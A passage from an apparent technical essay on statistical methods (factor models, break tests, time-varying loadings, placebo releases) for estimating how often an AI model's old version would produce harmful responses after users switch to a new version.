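As a rough calculation, suppose a group is exposed to a shock only through its non-work messages, so its loading is proportional to their share. A rise in that share from 53% to 73% would increase the loading by 38% in a year, or about 6% in ten weeks. For group B in week 5, a 6% error in the loading would make the imputed old-version rate wrong by about 2 per 100,000, which is small compared with the effect of 10. A 38% error would make it wrong by 11, more than the effect itself. Neither change would matter if the loading grew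 by the same proportion in every group.

The users have changed too. Chatterji and colleagues found that, among active users with gender-typical first names, the share with masculine names fell from about 80% in the months after ChatGPT's launch to 48% in June 2025. Use also grew faster in low- and middle-income countries. Reweighting groups can correct for these changes if the developer records the relevant traits. The study leaves out deleted conversations, banned accounts and people who declined to share their data. Those exclusions probably matter little for studying everyday use but could matter a great deal for studying harm.

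Use of Claude has also become more varied. According to NeuronFeed's summary of a March 2026 Anthropic report, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February 2026, down from 24% in November 2025. Anthropic (2026) took the February sample three months after releasing Claude Opus 4.5 and in the same week it released Opus 4.6, so the two samples alone are not enough to tell whether use would have diversified without the new models.

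Users may also become more skilled. According to PPC Land, the same report found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded in their conversations more often than newer users, even after adjusting for task, model, country and type of use. Part of the gap may be due to people with poor results leaving the product. But if users do learn with experience, including how to get around refusals, their loadings would grow. That growth would resemble the steady trend described above, with a different slope in each group.

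### Testing for a break

The most obvious precaution is to test the old logs for a break. Many tests estimate the pseudo-factors and compare the averages of their squares and products before and after each possible date. Baltagi and colleagues use the same comparison to estimate the date, then split the sample there and fit a separate model to each part. The error in the estimated date does not grow as the panel gets larger, and the method still has some ability to find the date if the analyst chose the wrong number of factors.

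These tests don't suit the developer's problem well. Baltagi and colleagues assume that the factors' variance stays constant, because the data can't distinguish larger factors from larger loadings. A test based on that assumption could flag a harmless change, such as all loadings rising by a third. It could also miss a change in A's loading alone, which would alter A's counterfactual but barely affect the estimated factors, since A is only one of 50 groups.

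Boldea and Hall describe two weaknesses in tests of a single series. The original versions can fail to detect a break even in very large samples, because the pseudo-factors have already absorbed it. A corrected version exists, but instability in other series can still contaminate the result for the series under test. No test of the logs can detect a change in A's old-version loading after A has stopped using the old version.

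Drifting donors are easier to handle than drifting switched groups. He and colleagues estimate the loadings before the intervention, then fit the later changes with a regression that follows the majority of units and ignores outliers. They designed the method for interventions that spill over to some donors, as when the United States moved its embassy to Jerusalem and neighbouring countries were affected. It would also treat a donor whose loading had changed as an outlier. In the version for a fixed number of units, at least half of the units plus one for each factor must be unaffected, which means 27 of 50 groups when there are two factors. If ten groups have switched, up to 13 donors could drift without spoiling the estimate, provided there are enough weeks after the release to average out the noise.

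### Using only recent weeks

A developer can also discard old data. This reduces the error from drift but increases the error from noise. Suppose a group's weekly readings have an error of 6 per 100,000, the factor typically varies by 1 around its average, and the loading takes a random step of about 0.5 each week. The approximate error in the group's current loading is then:

| Weeks used | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
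|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 21 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 52 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The best window is about 21 weeks, but eight weeks and a full year are only about 20% worse. If the steps were 2 instead of 0.5, the best window would be about five weeks, which is too short to estimate several factors. Discarding old data doesn't always help, even after a clear break. Bates and colleagues cite a study of American data from 1960 to 2007 in which factors estimated from the whole period were better than factors estimated only from the years before or after 1984.

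### Letting the loadings vary

Pelger and Xiong (2020), in *State-Varying Factor Models of Large Dimensions*, let the loadings depend on an observable variable, which they call the state. To estimate the loadings for a given value of the state, they give more weight to periods when it was close to that value, however long ago. In their study of American stock returns, the state was a measure of expected market volatility. A model with constant loadings needed three more factors to explain the same amount of variation, both in the data used to fit it and in new data.

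For harm logs, the state variable could be the share of non-work messages or whether schools are in term. Use is much easier to measure than harm, and Anthropic (2026) sampled enough conversations for its June report to show patterns of use by the hour. But Pelger and Xiong's theory covers only one state variable, which has to keep returning to its earlier values. School terms recur, but the share of non-work messages has risen from 53% to 73% and may never go back, which would leave a developer with no earlier weeks that resemble the present.

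*Wavelet Estimation for Factor Models with Time-Varying Loadings* (Cataño, Rodríguez-Caballero and colleagues, 2021) needs no state variable because it makes each loading a smooth function of time. It estimates the factors first and then fits the loadings with wavelets, which are short wave-shaped curves. By its rule, 52 weeks would require eight coefficients for each loading, or 400 for 50 groups and one factor. The method also requires the factors to be independent of the loadings, which would fail if people learned new ways around the model's refusals mainly in weeks when a jailbreak was spreading. Finally, a curve fitted up to the release does not determine the loading after it.

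### Measuring drift with placebo releases

Placebo releases are more useful for measuring drift than for removing it. As in the earlier check on confidence intervals, the developer pretends that some groups switched versions in a past week. It then records how the errors in those groups' imputed rates grow in the weeks after the pretended release. The error from a drifting loading tends to grow over time, while counting error stays about the same if traffic is steady.

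Suppose the errors for group B after eight weeks are typically 9 per 100,000, and counting error alone would produce errors of 7. The remaining error is √(9² − 7²), or about 5.7 per 100,000, and includes drift and any other failure of the model. The developer could widen B's interval to include this error or stop imputing B's old-version rate after a few weeks. The developer would need many pretend releases at different dates to estimate the error reliably, because all the groups share the same shocks in any one week.

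A placebo release can reveal only the ordinary drift of past weeks, not a change that arrives with a real release, such as publicity that draws A's users towards riskier topics. The only direct protection is to keep some randomly chosen users in A on the old version. This would show that the old version's rate is 22 per 100,000, not 16. However, if A produces 100,000 responses a week and 5% still come from the old version, the developer would need about 49 weeks to reduce the counting error to 3 per 100,000, half the gap between those two rates. If half came from the old version, it would need about five weeks.
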